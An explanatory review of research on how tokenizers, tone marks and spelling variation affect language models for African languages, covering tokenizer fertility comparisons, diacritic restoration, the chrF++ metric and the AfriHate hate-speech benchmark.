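A language's ratio to English is its fertility divided by that of English. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) measured both for 19 African languages and 11 tokenizers in June 2026, using about 1,000 FLORES sentences that professionals had translated into every language. Somide first converted all the text to the compact Unicode form, so text with separate combining marks could need more tokens. The table shows tokens per word for four tokenizers.

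| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gemma 4 | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Hausa | 2.14 | 1.64 | 1.85 | 1.91 |
| Yorùbá | 3.14 | 2.26 | 2.55 | 1.69 |
| isiZulu | 3.58 | 2.75 | 3.18 | 2.86 |
| Amharic | 11.92 | 8.97 | 3.04 | 7.91 |

Every African language needed more tokens per word than English on every tokenizer. On GPT-5's, Hausa and Afrikaans both needed 1.35 times as many as English. In a separate set of news translations, Nigerian Pidgin needed only 3% more than English. Latin-script languages with few unusual letters need few extra tokens, while N'ko needs the most, at 10.87 tokens per word on GPT-5's tokenizer.

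Google's Gemma 4 cuts Amharic's ratio to English from 7.36 to 2.47. Its vocabulary is larger than GPT-5's (262,000 tokens against 200,000), but size alone does not explain the improvement. Gemma 4 barely improves N'ko, while Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, reduces N'ko to 7.47 tokens per word with only 152,000 tokens. The result depends on whether the sample contained enough of the script for its characters to get their own tokens. Yorùbá also supports this explanation, since it has fewer tokens per word than Hausa on BLOOM, an open model designed to be multilingual. Its marks therefore do not in themselves require many tokens.

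GPT-5's tokenizer improves on GPT-4's for Yorùbá by doubling the vocabulary and no longer cutting words at combining marks. It uses 28% fewer tokens per Yorùbá word. It also uses 33% fewer per Igbo word, although normalised Igbo text rarely needs combining marks, so the larger vocabulary probably accounts for most of the reduction in both languages.

Text that splits into more tokens costs more to process, because providers charge by the token, and less of it fits within the limit on how many tokens a model can take in at once. With GPT-5's tokenizer, a limit of 128,000 tokens holds about 105,000 English words or 14,300 Amharic ones. Twenty solved examples in a prompt, as in the GPT-4o test on *AfriHate*, would use several times as many tokens in Amharic as in English.

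### Tokens per word and tokens per meaning

Somide reads the ratio as the number of tokens that speakers of a language pay for the same meaning as an English speaker. That holds only if a translation has as many words as the original. IsiZulu packs into one word what English spreads over several: *ngiyabathanda* means "I love them". The ratio for equal meaning is

tokens in isiZulu ÷ tokens in English = ratio of fertilities × (isiZulu words ÷ English words)

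If an isiZulu translation needed 70 words for every 100 in English, the ratio of 2.26 on GPT-5's tokenizer would fall to about 1.6 for the same content. For a language that uses more and shorter words than English, fertility (tokens per word) would understate the tokens needed relative to English. Somide's estimates of a company's yearly spending start from 1,000 words in every language, so they have the same error. Somide does acknowledge that word counts are unreliable for languages such as isiZulu, isiXhosa and Kinyarwanda.

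*Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) compared the same sentences in 111 languages with their English versions, by number of tokens (on Qwen 3's tokenizer) and by number of characters, which avoids having to define a word. The two ratios would match if the extra tokens came only from longer text, but the token ratio was higher in every language. Odia, spoken in India, needed about ten times as many tokens as English for a similar number of characters. Script predicted the excess better than the amount of available text did. Hindi, which has plenty of text, still needed more than four times as many tokens as English.

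Counting by characters also skews comparisons between scripts, because one Ge'ez character represents what takes two Latin letters to write. Somide found that Latin-script languages do best, followed by Ge'ez and then N'ko, whether counting by words, characters or bytes. The large gap for Amharic is therefore reliable, but isiZulu's exact position among the Latin-script languages is uncertain.

A shortage of text only partly explains these gaps. In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained about 7,000 single-language tokenizers covering 97 languages. Even with equal amounts of text and vocabulary sizes, and comparable content, some languages needed many more tokens than others. Vocabulary size and the rule that cuts text into chunks mattered, and the best vocabulary size varied by language.

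### Do languages with more tokens per word get lower scores?

Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, compared fertility with accuracy on AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages on mathematics, general facts, geography, economics and law. They tested 11 models, mostly from 2024, and could calculate fertility for 10 of them, since OpenAI has not published the tokenizer of its o1 model. For each model and subject they fitted a straight line:

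accuracy = intercept + slope × fertility

The 10 models and five subjects give 50 lines, all with negative slopes, meaning that languages with more tokens per word tended to have lower accuracy. Of the 50 slopes, 24 were statistically significant at the 5% level. Two or three would be expected to pass that level by chance even if there were no real relationship, so Lundin and colleagues corrected for multiple tests, which left 12. The steepest slope was Llama 3.1 405B's in economics, where each extra token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 18.5 percentage points.

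All 50 slopes are negative, but they are not independent observations because every line uses the same 16 languages. If the languages with high fertility are also the ones models are weakest in, every line will slope downwards. The significant results are also concentrated in weaker models. Nine of the 12 come from Phi-4, Qwen 2.5 32B and Pixtral 12B, and none come from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek R1.

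A language with little text gets few merges when developers train the tokenizer, which raises its fertility. The model also has little text from which to learn the language, which lowers its accuracy. Scarce text would therefore produce both high fertility and low accuracy even if splitting words did no harm. Lundin and colleagues do not claim that high fertility causes the low accuracy, and their data cannot show whether splitting, scarce text, or both reduce accuracy.

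Somide looked for the same link across 15 languages and found a correlation of only 0.04 between the ratio to English on GPT-4o's tokenizer and GPT-4o's average accuracy on three benchmarks. Wolof, at 1.52 times English, averaged 37.0% accuracy, while Amharic, at 7.36 times, averaged 59.3%. This fits Lundin and colleagues' results for GPT-4o, where the link was significant in only one of the five subjects before correction and in none after. There could still be an effect, because 15 languages are too few to detect a modest one and differences in training text could hide it.

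The two studies also disagree about Amharic. Lundin and colleagues describe its fertility (tokens per word) as intermediate in a range where Swahili has 2.8, while Somide counts 11.9 for Llama 3.1. At 11.9, the economics regression line for Llama 3.1 405B would predict an accuracy well below zero. The studies must differ in how tokens or words were counted, so we can learn little from the Token Tax regressions about splitting as extreme as in Somide's Amharic figures.

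### Experiments that change only the tokenizer

To separate the tokenizer's effect from the effect of the amount of training text, researchers have to train the same model on the same text with different tokenizers. Regmi and colleagues did this with small models for Nepali and English. With equal computation, the model whose tokenizer kept marks attached to letters predicted unseen Nepali text 4.43% better, partly because it used fewer tokens per word and so trained on more text. When they gave the other model enough extra computation to train on the same text, the gap shrank to 0.65%. They ran each condition only once, so a difference that small could be chance.

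In *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?*, Antall and Saha (2026) ran controlled comparisons in Amharic and Hausa on the task of finding dates and the names of people, places and organisations in news text. Amharic builds many words by fitting vowels around a root of consonants. The root s-b-r gives ሰበረ ("he broke") and ሰባሪ ("breaker"), which share only their first character because the other characters combine the same consonants with different vowels. No token made of a string of characters can capture the shared root, so Antall and Saha built a tokenizer that gives the root its own token.

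Compared with byte-pair encoding, a root-based tokenizer changes three things at once. It groups words by root, usually splits them into more pieces, and alters the effect of taking a word's label from its first piece rather than from the average of all its pieces, a choice that papers often don't report. Antall and Saha varied each of the three separately, and repeated the main comparisons with new code and a different way of finding roots.

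To isolate the value of roots, a control tokenizer split words identically but assigned roots at random. Real roots scored 4.86 F1 points higher than random ones in the first implementation and 4.65 points higher in the second. The other two factors were less stable. In the first implementation, the root tokenizers looked slightly worse than byte-pair encoding when the label came from the first piece, and 7 to 9 points better when it came from the average. In two larger multilingual models trained by other researchers, choosing between the first piece and the average changed the score by less than a point.

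They also isolated the effect of splitting by shrinking the vocabulary of byte-pair encoding, which breaks words into more tokens. In Amharic, going from about 1.6 to 3.2 tokens per word raised F1 by 7.7 points, but going to about 3.9 erased the gain. In Hausa, every increase lowered F1, by up to 10.7 points. GPT-5's nine tokens per Amharic word are far outside the range they tested, while Gemma 4's three are close to the number that scored best. These results come from models with one to two million parameters, trained from scratch on fewer than 2,000 sentences per language, and F1 scores were mostly below 30, so they are weak evidence of how commercial models behave.

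Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) ran the largest controlled experiment, reported in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*. They trained 1.27-billion-parameter models with 54 different tokenizers, keeping the text mixture, model design and number of training tokens the same, and measured how well each model predicted text in 31 languages. Changing the tokenizer mattered more for languages with less training text (a rank correlation of −0.52). Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training sample made prediction worse in all 31. Training the tokenizer only on English worsened prediction more, on average, than any other single change.

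When Meister and colleagues gave low-resource languages equal or extra shares of the sample used to train the tokenizer, the model's predictions in those languages got worse. In one test, Tamil received the largest share, and predictions in Tamil worsened most. The researchers suspect that the model had too little Tamil text to learn what its many new tokens meant. If so, a better tokenizer for Yorùbá may do little good without more Yorùbá text to train the model on.

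These experiments separate the tokenizer from the data, but only for small models and mostly for languages outside Africa. Bengali and Tamil, the languages with the least text in Meister and colleagues' set, have far more text than Yorùbá or Amharic. No experiment here varies both the tokenizer and the amount of text in an African language, so how much each contributes to the gap with English is still unknown. Prediction quality is also an indirect measure of how well a model judges toxicity and handles marked spelling.

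## Experiments with tone marks and variable spelling

Researchers can measure the effect of spelling more directly by changing only the marks or letters in a text and comparing a model's scores on the two versions. Some of these experiments give the model African-language text as input, while others test whether it can produce the right marks itself.

### Reading Yorùbá with and without its marks

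An early experiment seemed to show that marks make word vectors much worse. A word vector is a list of numbers that stands for a word, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. Adewumi, Liwicki and Liwicki (2020), in *The Challenge of Diacritics in Yorùbá Embeddings*, trained word vectors on Yorùbá Wikipedia twice, once with the marks as written and once with every mark removed. They then checked whether words that people rate as similar also had similar vectors. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the vectors trained on marked text scored 26.0 and those trained on unmarked text scored 86.79.

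The second number is probably an accident of the test. Its 353 word pairs had standard Yorùbá marks, and a vocabulary built from unmarked text contains no marked words. Scoring programs usually skip a pair if they don't know one of the words, so the 86.79 may rest on the few pairs in which neither word has a mark. There may have been only five. The rank correlations for the two kinds of unmarked vectors are exactly 90 and 60, while all the others run to two decimal places, and with five pairs a rank correlation on this scale is always a multiple of ten. The unmarked vectors also did better when Adewumi and colleagues took the marks off the test pairs, but the paper doesn't report by how much. The unmarked vectors may really be better, but the size of the gap is unreliable.

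Wikipedia's writers mark Yorùbá inconsistently, which may explain the direction of the result. In a passage about Jupiter that Adewumi and colleagues reproduce, the planet's name has its accents and almost nothing else does. If half the writers mark a word and half don't, a program treats it as two rarer words. Removing the marks merges them, but it also merges words that really are different. It is unclear how much merging took place, since the number of distinct spellings fell by only 2%, from 275,356 to 269,915.

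Translation is a better test because the model has whole sentences to work with. Adelani and colleagues trained systems to translate Yorùbá into English, then trained them again on the same text without marks. The table gives the systems' BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how many sequences of one to four words a translation shares with a reference translation.

| Training text | Marked Yorùbá | Unmarked Yorùbá |
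|---|---|---|
| Religious magazines | 9.6 | 9.3 |
| Religious magazines and the Bible | 10.8 | 10.5 |
| The same plus 10,070 sentences of news, talks and other text | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Magazines and the Bible first, then fine-tuning on the 10,070 | 13.2 | 13.9 |
| mT5, a multilingual Google model, fine-tuned on the 10,070 | 16.3 | 16.3 |

Adelani and colleagues conclude that tone marks help when all the training text is religious and the test text is not, because the model needs the marks to choose between a word's meanings. With more varied training text, they argue, context is enough. This explanation is reasonable, but the results hardly support it. Each score has a margin of error of 0.3 or 0.4, so the two small advantages for marked text could be due to chance, and the largest difference in the table favours unmarked text.

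Chen, Adebara and Abdul-Mageed (2024), in *Interplay of Machine Translation, Diacritics, and Diacritization*, repeated the comparison for 36 African languages that use diacritics, using only text from the Bible. They trained a small model from scratch for each language on up to about 5,000 sentences. With the largest training sets, the average BLEU was 3.32 with marks and 3.39 without, and no training size gave a significant difference. But systems with a BLEU below 4 translate so poorly that any benefit from marks would be hard to detect.

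Their 19 European languages are more informative because they had up to a million sentences each. At that size, the average score was 24.49 with marks and 24.21 without, and 89% of the languages did better with marks. At 125,000 sentences, 95% did, but at 625,000 only half did, which nobody has explained. Marks may therefore give a small benefit once a system is good enough to use them. Chen and colleagues suggest the benefit is small because neighbouring words usually make the meaning clear and ambiguous words may be rare in running text.

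Both translation studies trained and tested each model on the same kind of text, so neither measured what happens when a model that learned Yorùbá from carefully marked scripture has to read unmarked tweets.

### Merging Amharic letters that sound alike

The equivalent experiment for Amharic merges the characters that people now pronounce the same, so that each sound has a single spelling. Belay, Yimam and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Normalization for Bi-directional Amharic-English Neural Machine Translation*, collected 888,837 Amharic-English sentence pairs and fine-tuned M2M-100, Facebook's multilingual translation model, on them with and without the merged characters. Merging raised BLEU from 34.12 to 37.79 for translation into English and from 29.65 to 32.74 for translation into Amharic.

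The two gains can have different causes. For translation into Amharic, merging also changes the reference translation, so a model that chooses the right word but spells it with a different *h* scores higher after merging, even though its translation is no better. For translation into English, the reference contains no Amharic, so the gain of 3.67 points must come from the change to the input. A word that had three spellings now has one, so the model sees all the examples of that word in the same spelling.

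In *A Case Against Implicit Standards*, Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of merging on the scoring from its effect on the model. They translated English into Amharic with no merging, with merging in the training text, and with merging only in the finished translation and its reference. They tested each procedure on a small model trained from scratch and on NLLB-600M, a version of Meta's translation model for 200 languages. The scores are in BLEU.

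| Model | No merging | Merged in training | Merged only for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained from scratch | 12.32 | 9.31 | 12.56 |
| NLLB-600M, fine-tuned | 19.09 | 19.71 | 19.78 |

Training NLLB-600M on merged text improved its score no more than merging at the scoring stage did, and it lowered the small model's score by three points. A more aggressive scheme, which also merged characters with similar but not identical sounds, lowered the two scores to 6.22 and 17.13. Nigatu and colleagues trained each model only once. They tested on sentences with at least nine of the affected characters, so the effect on ordinary text would probably be smaller. Their result doesn't contradict the gain Belay and colleagues measured in translation into English, because merging can help when the merged text is the model's input without helping when it is the output.

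*Whispering in Amharic* (2025) reports the same scoring effect for speech. It describes fine-tuning Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, and merging the characters only when comparing its transcripts with the correct ones. The merging improved the best version's word and character error rates without changing its transcripts.

Merging characters that sound alike in Amharic causes problems in other languages. Four characters that stand for the same syllable in Amharic have four different sounds in Tigrinya. An Amharic reader accepts both ዓይን and አይን as "eye", but the second spelling means nothing in Tigrinya. In Ge'ez, the old language that Ethiopian and Eritrean churches still use, ሰረገ means "to hold a wedding" and ሠረገ means "to get inside". Nigatu and colleagues found that training on merged text made transfer between these languages worse. Even merging only the characters that sound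 alike in Tigrinya lowered the fine-tuned NLLB-600M's Tigrinya score from 22.71 to 21.41.

The most relevant finding for toxicity comes from earlier work by Belay and colleagues, which they cite. Merging spelling variants improved Amharic search, but they advise against it for sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive or negative. Judging insults is closer to sentiment analysis than to search. Search works better when all spellings of a word match, but a classifier might use the spelling as a clue to the writer's identity or mood.

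### Training on the spellings people use

Nigerian Pidgin has no agreed spelling that could be restored or that variants could be merged into. Linguists have proposed standards, but Pidgin speakers have not adopted them, and schools teach in English. In a Pidgin Bible, the word for "because" is spelled *because* 265 times and *bikos* 1,108 times. In transcripts of Pidgin conversations, it is spelled *because* 243 times and never *bikos*.

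Lin, Scholman and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Orthographic Variation Improves NLP Performance for Nigerian Pidgin*, trained models on a wider range of spellings. They first listed the patterns by which Pidgin writers respell words, such as *c* becoming *k*, *th* becoming *d* or *t*, and *-er* becoming *-a*. A program then applied these rules to training sentences. Since the rules can produce spellings nobody would use, such as *onytin* for "anything", the program converted each candidate back into sounds and gave priority to those that sounded most like the original word. This produced sentences such as "E kome lata dey serve as pionir", meaning "Later, he began serving as a pioneer".

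Of these experiments, the test on tweets comes closest to testing toxicity. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two English models, BERT and RoBERTa, to judge the sentiment of Pidgin tweets, with and without 100 respelled sentences in the training data. The respelled sentences raised RoBERTa's F1 from 80.1 to 82.2 and BERT's from 79.7 to 80.2. RoBERTa's gain is surprisingly large for 100 sentences added to about 6,700, and 100 was the best of several amounts they tried. With 8,000 respelled sentences, RoBERTa scored 81.1, still higher than with none. English pretraining mattered far more, as a version of RoBERTa trained only on the Pidgin tweets scored 68.4.

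In translation from Pidgin to English, adding respelled sentences alone raised BLEU from 32.56 to 33.52. Adding real text from two other sources instead gave 33.41, and adding both gave 33.95. Another test used a model trained only on religious magazines to translate transcripts of conversations, where spelling habits differ. The benefit grew steadily with the number of respelled sentences, up to 0.72 BLEU points at 20,000. These gains are small, but Lin and colleagues got them without collecting any new text.

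Some developers still prefer a single spelling. In *Sometin Beta Pass Notin*, Ogun (2026) trained a speech recogniser for Nigerian languages and replaced *they*, *de* and *dey* with the most frequent form, *dey*, in the Pidgin training transcripts. *Say* and *sey* sound alike but are not interchangeable, so a language model chose the more likely one based on the surrounding words. Ogun left the test transcripts as people had written them, so the scoring was not made more lenient.

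### When marks help a reader and when they hurt

A simple explanation fits most of these results, though no experiment here tests it fully. Models work best with spellings that were common in their training text. Marks carry information, but they also divide a word's examples among several spellings, which is a bigger problem for languages with little text. When writers use marks inconsistently, as on Yorùbá Wikipedia, the marks can do more harm than good. When marks are consistent and training text is plentiful, as for the European languages, they help a little. Respelled Pidgin helps because it adds spellings that the model will encounter later.

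This would mean that Yorùbá writers who mark their words fully can be at a disadvantage with a model that learned mostly from unmarked web pages, because fully marked words are rarer in that text and often split into more tokens. A model trained mainly on marked scripture should instead do worse on unmarked text. Which weakness a commercial chatbot has depends on its training text, which the companies do not publish.

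None of these experiments gave a chat model the same Yorùbá prompt with and without tone marks, and none used hateful or abusive text. Sentiment experiments in Pidgin and Amharic suggest that spelling can change results by a few points, but classifying sentiment is a different task from detecting toxicity, and the Pidgin models date from before 2020. A direct test would take little work. Native speakers could add tone marks to the Yorùbá tweets in *AfriHate*, and researchers could compare a model's labels for the two versions of each tweet.

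### Putting the marks back

A model that writes Yorùbá, for example when translating, cannot rely on readers to work out the meaning of unmarked words, so it has to write the marks correctly. Diacritic restoration, the task of adding missing marks to a text, isolates this skill. Developers can easily make training data by removing the marks from correctly marked text, and they then train a model to restore them. But correctly marked text is hard to find, and most of it is religious.

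Chen and colleagues trained models to restore missing marks, using about 5,000 Bible sentences per language. The models got an average of 20.3% of marks wrong across the African languages, but the error rate depended heavily on how much a language uses marks. It ranged from 9.7% in Gidar, where one character in a thousand has a mark, to 33.0% in Ndogo, where about a quarter do. Training one model to both restore marks and translate raised the average translation score from 1.06 to 2.31 BLEU with only 1,000 sentences, but the gain had nearly disappeared by 5,000, and restoration got worse.

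The standard test for Yorùbá is *YAD* (Olawole, Alabi and colleagues, 2024), which has 3,330 test sentences from news, talks, books and other sources. The model receives 60% of them with no marks at all and 20% with the dots under letters but no tone marks. The remaining 20% also have a word missing or two words swapped, so the model has to repair the sentence as well as restore the marks.

Olawole and colleagues found that a model pretrained only on Yorùbá did better than much larger multilingual ones. After fine-tuning, their Oyo-T5-base (280 million parameters) scored 70.2 BLEU, compared with 66.8 for the best multilingual model, AfriTeVa-V2-large (871 million parameters), and 49.5 for mT5-base.

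The source of the marked text also strongly affected the results. In a version of the test with all marks removed, a model that learned to restore marks from the Bible alone scored 88.1 on unseen Bible verses and 57.2 on the YAD sentences. Adding religious magazines and YAD's own training sentences raised the YAD score to 78.7.

The October 2026 paper on Yo-ByT5 uses the same test sentences but measures errors on individual letters. Yo-ByT5 processes raw bytes, so it doesn't depend on how a tokenizer splits marked words. It gets about one marked letter in ten wrong, and 14.86% of words, or about one in seven. Tone marks cause more of its errors than dots do. Bible text makes up 78% of its training sentences, and Gali and Muhammad warn that the model may do less well on informal writing.

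Models sometimes change the words themselves instead of just adding marks. Such changes made up only 0.84% of Yo-ByT5's errors, compared with 22.91% for OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss:120b and 26.42% for a fine-tuned mT5-base, which otherwise matched Yo-ByT5. gpt-oss:120b left the underlying letters intact in 53.4% of sentences shorter than 60 characters but in only 3.0% of those with 240 or more. Longer sentences offer more chances for error, but a user who asks it to mark a whole paragraph should expect some of the words to change too.

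Gali and Muhammad tested only one chat model, so their results don't show that every chat model is worse than a specialised one. They report that Toyin and colleagues compared 12 large language models with specialised programs on Arabic and Yorùbá in 2025, and several of the language models did better. The smaller language models often invented or damaged text.

For their 2021 paper, Adelani and colleagues ran English sentences through Google Translate. The Yorùbá output lacked many marks and scored only 3.7 BLEU, but the same translations scored 10.6 after a restoration program added marks. Four native speakers rated 100 of Google's original sentences from 1 to 5, giving them 1.74 for marks, 3.74 for fluency and 3.69 for conveying the meaning, the highest meaning score of the three systems they rated. A much smaller model trained on well-marked text got 4.91 for marks but only 3.12 for meaning.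 Readers could evidently follow the poorly marked text, and the BLEU score greatly exaggerated the damage.

### Learning to write tone in Limbum

A wrong tone mark can give a sentence a false meaning, whereas a missing one leaves the reader to guess. In *Tone Generation in an Unsupported Language*, Babalola, Ankeli and Ntohsi (2026) measured how often a model writes wrong marks in Limbum, a language of north-western Cameroon. They fine-tuned a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, which was not originally trained on Limbum, to translate English into it. Limbum spelling marks low, falling and rising tones and leaves high and mid tones unmarked. For example, *làa* means "say" and *laa* means "cook".

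The training set had 7,062 sentence pairs and the test set had 883, nearly all from the New Testament, with some dictionary entries. The New Testament file first had to be converted because it used an old font that stored Limbum letters as French ones, so that *á* stood for the vowel ε and an *è* after a vowel stood for a low tone mark. The conversion reduced the share of running words that appeared ambiguous in tone from 57% to 35%.

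Babalola and colleagues call those 35% of words contested. A word is contested if it appears in the training text with at least two tone patterns, and the second most common pattern accounts for at least 10% of its uses and occurs at least three times. Many are short grammatical words, such as *a* ("they") and *à* (which marks a singular subject, among other uses). A model has to use context to choose the right pattern for a contested word, whereas it can memorise the fixed patterns of the remaining words.

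In direct fine-tuning, the model learned to translate English directly into Limbum with tone marks. In another version, each tone mark was a separate token. In the other versions, the model translated into Limbum without tone marks, and a second program added them, either by picking each word's most frequent marked spelling or by using ByT5, the byte-level model that Yo-ByT5 also builds on. The tone columns show the percentage of words with the right marks.

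| Method | chrF++ | Fixed-pattern words | Contested words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 44.3 | 98.5 | 88.1 |
| Tone marks as separate tokens | 44.4 | 98.5 | 87.7 |
| No marks, then most frequent spelling | 41.1 | 98.2 | 64.2 |
| No marks, then ByT5 | 44.9 | 98.4 | 86.0 |

The model learned fixed tone almost perfectly from about 7,000 sentence pairs, but it got about one contested word in eight wrong, and none of the alternatives did better. Separate tokens could not help because NLLB-200's tokenizer already preserves every mark in Limbum. Even when Babalola and colleagues gave ByT5 the correct Limbum sentences to restore, with only the marks removed, it got 91.3% of contested words right, because some of the information it needed was not in the unmarked sentences.

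These percentages cover only the words that the model translated correctly apart from tone, which are about half of the words in the reference translations. The model may do worse on tone in the other, harder half. The text is also almost entirely biblical, so the experiment provides little evidence about tone in everyday Limbum.

### Why chrF++ barely registers a wrong mark

The chrF++ scores in the table differ by less than a point between the three best methods, which would lead most readers to treat them as equal. The measure works as follows:

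1. Count every sequence of one to six characters in the output and in the reference translation, ignoring spaces. Do the same for single words and pairs of neighbouring words. That makes eight kinds of sequence.
2. For each kind, work out the precision (the share of the output's sequences that are also in the reference) and the recall (the share of the reference's sequences that are also in the output).
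3. Average the eight precisions to get P and the eight recalls to get R.
4. Combine them, giving recall more weight:

chrF++ = 100 × 5PR ÷ (4P + R)

One of the Limbum outputs translates a verse that begins "He who says he is in the light". Its only tone error is *laa* ("cook") in place of *làa* ("say"). The corrected sentence can serve as the reference, with each accented letter counted as one character and each punctuation mark at the edge of a word counted as a separate word.

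| Kind of sequence | In the reference | Also in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 character | 63 | 62 |
| 2 characters | 62 | 60 |
| 3 characters | 61 | 58 |
| 4 characters | 60 | 56 |
| 5 characters | 59 | 54 |
| 6 characters | 58 | 52 |
| Single words | 26 | 25 |
| Pairs of words | 25 | 23 |

The output and the reference have the same length, so P and R are equal and the score is the average of the eight shares, 94.1 out of 100. The output gets this score even though it says the man is in the light instead of saying that he cooks. Changing any other single letter in the middle of a word would lower the score by about as much, whether or not it changed the meaning.

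A loss of six points in one sentence is noticeable, but the effect on a whole test set is smaller. Only about one in 40 words in the Limbum references has a counterpart in the output that is right except for its tone, and chrF++ pools the counts from all the sentences. To measure the overall effect, Babalola and colleagues removed every tone mark from both the outputs and the references. The score rose from 44.3 to 46.2, so tone errors had lowered it by 1.9 points in total.

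The result is very different when the marks are missing only from the output. Translations without any marks scored 30.0 against the marked references, 14 points below direct fine-tuning. chrF++ therefore penalises leaving out all the marks, which readers of Yorùbá seem able to cope with, far more than occasional errors in an almost fully marked text, even when those errors change a word's meaning from "say" to "cook".

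Counting tone errors word by word has the opposite fault, because it treats every difference from the reference as a mistake. A Limbum speaker on the team read 100 of the directly translated sentences, all containing contested words, without knowing which system had produced them. The automatic comparison found 62 tone mismatches in those sentences, but the speaker found only 13 errors. The most common mismatch was between *a* and *à*, and the speaker accepted both as correct in some sentences, such as the Limbum for "God created the heaven and the earth".

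If that ratio held for all contested words, the true error rate would be closer to 2 or 3 in 100 than to 12. This is a rough estimate from a single reader, who is one of the paper's three authors and may have missed some errors. The errors this reader found were mostly serious, changing the meaning in 10 of the 12 sentences that had any.

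## Hate speech benchmarks labelled by native speakers

*AfriHate*, the source of the labelled tweets in the opening section, tests toxicity detection directly. It has 90,437 tweets in Algerian and Moroccan Arabic, Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Nigerian Pidgin, Oromo, Somali, Swahili, Tigrinya, Twi, isiXhosa, isiZulu and Yorùbá. Native speakers labelled each tweet hateful, abusive or neutral, so a model's score shows how closely its labels match those of people who know the language and its local context.

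### Finding and labelling the tweets

A random sample of tweets would contain very few hateful ones, so Muhammad and colleagues searched tweets from 2012 to 2023 for words that often appear in hateful or abusive posts. Twitter's search tool could filter by language only for Amharic and Tigrinya, so they also searched by hashtag, location and user name. Their lists had 68 hateful and 109 abusive keywords for Yorùbá, but only 23 and 26 for Nigerian Pidgin. Native speakers suggested some of the words, and others came from published lists of slurs or from an anonymous form filled in by followers of social media influencers. For Kinyarwanda and Twi, native speakers collected every tweet by hand, partly from the accounts of public figures who often post hateful content.

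Keyword searches also return harmless tweets, because a word like *aboki* is an insult only in some places. Most of the Hausa tweets in a pilot were neutral. For eight languages, annotators therefore first searched a pool of tweets for those likely to be hateful or abusive. Three annotators then labelled each selected tweet, and the original pick counted as a fourth vote. For the other seven languages, three or four annotators labelled each tweet without this first step, and the majority label became final.

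The classes are still very uneven. Muhammad and colleagues report that 58.0% of the Tigrinya tweets are hateful, compared with 3.1% of the Yorùbá ones. In Twi, 84.0% are abusive and 4.6% are neutral. These shares depend on how the team searched for tweets, so they are a poor measure of how common hate is in each language.

The definition of hate matters too. In *AfriHate*, politics was the most common target of hate in Amharic, Oromo, Kinyarwanda, Somali and Tigrinya. *A Survey on Automatic Online Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (Das, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) covers the rules of five social media companies, none of which lists political affiliation as a protected characteristic. A model that applied Meta's or TikTok's rules perfectly would therefore disagree with the *AfriHate* annotators about many tweets, even if it understood every word. The survey also notes that posts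 labelled as hate speech in one study are labelled as abusive language in another.

### How often the annotators agreed

Muhammad and colleagues measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which compares the annotators with people who choose labels at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

Here k is the number of labels, and observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs who gave a tweet the same label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and isiZulu. With three labels, two annotators therefore agreed on about 64% of the Somali and Tigrinya tweets and 87% of the Kinyarwanda and isiZulu ones.

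This kappa assumes that someone guessing would use each label equally often, which makes agreement look better when one class dominates. Two annotators who labelled the Twi tweets at random, in the dataset's own proportions, would agree 72% of the time and get a kappa of 0.58. The real Twi annotators reached 0.75, which is better than random labelling but less impressive than it first appears.

Annotator agreement does not predict model scores very well, although the tweets on which annotators disagree are presumably hard for models too. Swahili has a kappa of only 0.55, yet both models compared below did best on it.

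### Fine-tuned African models against GPT-4o

Muhammad and colleagues fine-tuned four existing models that had been pretrained on African languages. The best on average was AfroXLMR-76L, which they trained both on each language separately and on all 15 together. They also prompted GPT-4o and nine open models with definitions of the three labels and up to 20 solved examples.

The fairest comparison uses the scores for each class, which are available for AfroXLMR-76L and for GPT-4o with 20 examples. Averaged over the 15 languages, the version of AfroXLMR-76L trained on all of them had a macro-F1 of 74.3, and GPT-4o had 68.0. AfroXLMR-76L did better in 12 languages, though its lead in Nigerian Pidgin was only 0.2 points. On the hate class alone, AfroXLMR-76L averaged 67.0 and GPT-4o averaged 62.1.

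The results vary a great deal by language. In the table, "fine-tuned" means AfroXLMR-76L trained on all 15 languages.

| Language | Hateful tweets in dataset | Fine-tuned, hate F1 | GPT-4o, hate F1 | Fine-tuned, macro-F1 | GPT-4o, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| isiZulu | 147 | 79.55 | 67.78 | 84.34 | 70.63 |
| Yorùbá | 150 | 11.76 | 53.01 | 59.41 | 71.48 |
| isiXhosa | 210 | 71.95 | 38.46 | 81.57 | 57.74 |
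| Hausa | 343 | 72.83 | 40.77 | 78.05 | 59.44 |
| Somali | 388 | 32.94 | 44.91 | 60.91 | 62.94 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 1,177 | 49.10 | 56.67 | 63.71 | 63.53 |
| Tigrinya | 2,940 | 84.97 | 64.38 | 74.45 | 56.23 |
| Swahili | 3,974 | 88.33 | 80.49 | 89.50 | 83.29 |

These scores come from one run of the fine-tuned model and one prompt for GPT-4o, so differences of a point or two mean little. The table leaves out the models trained on a single language because their Igbo and Swahili scores are identical to the last digit, so at least one set must be a copying error.

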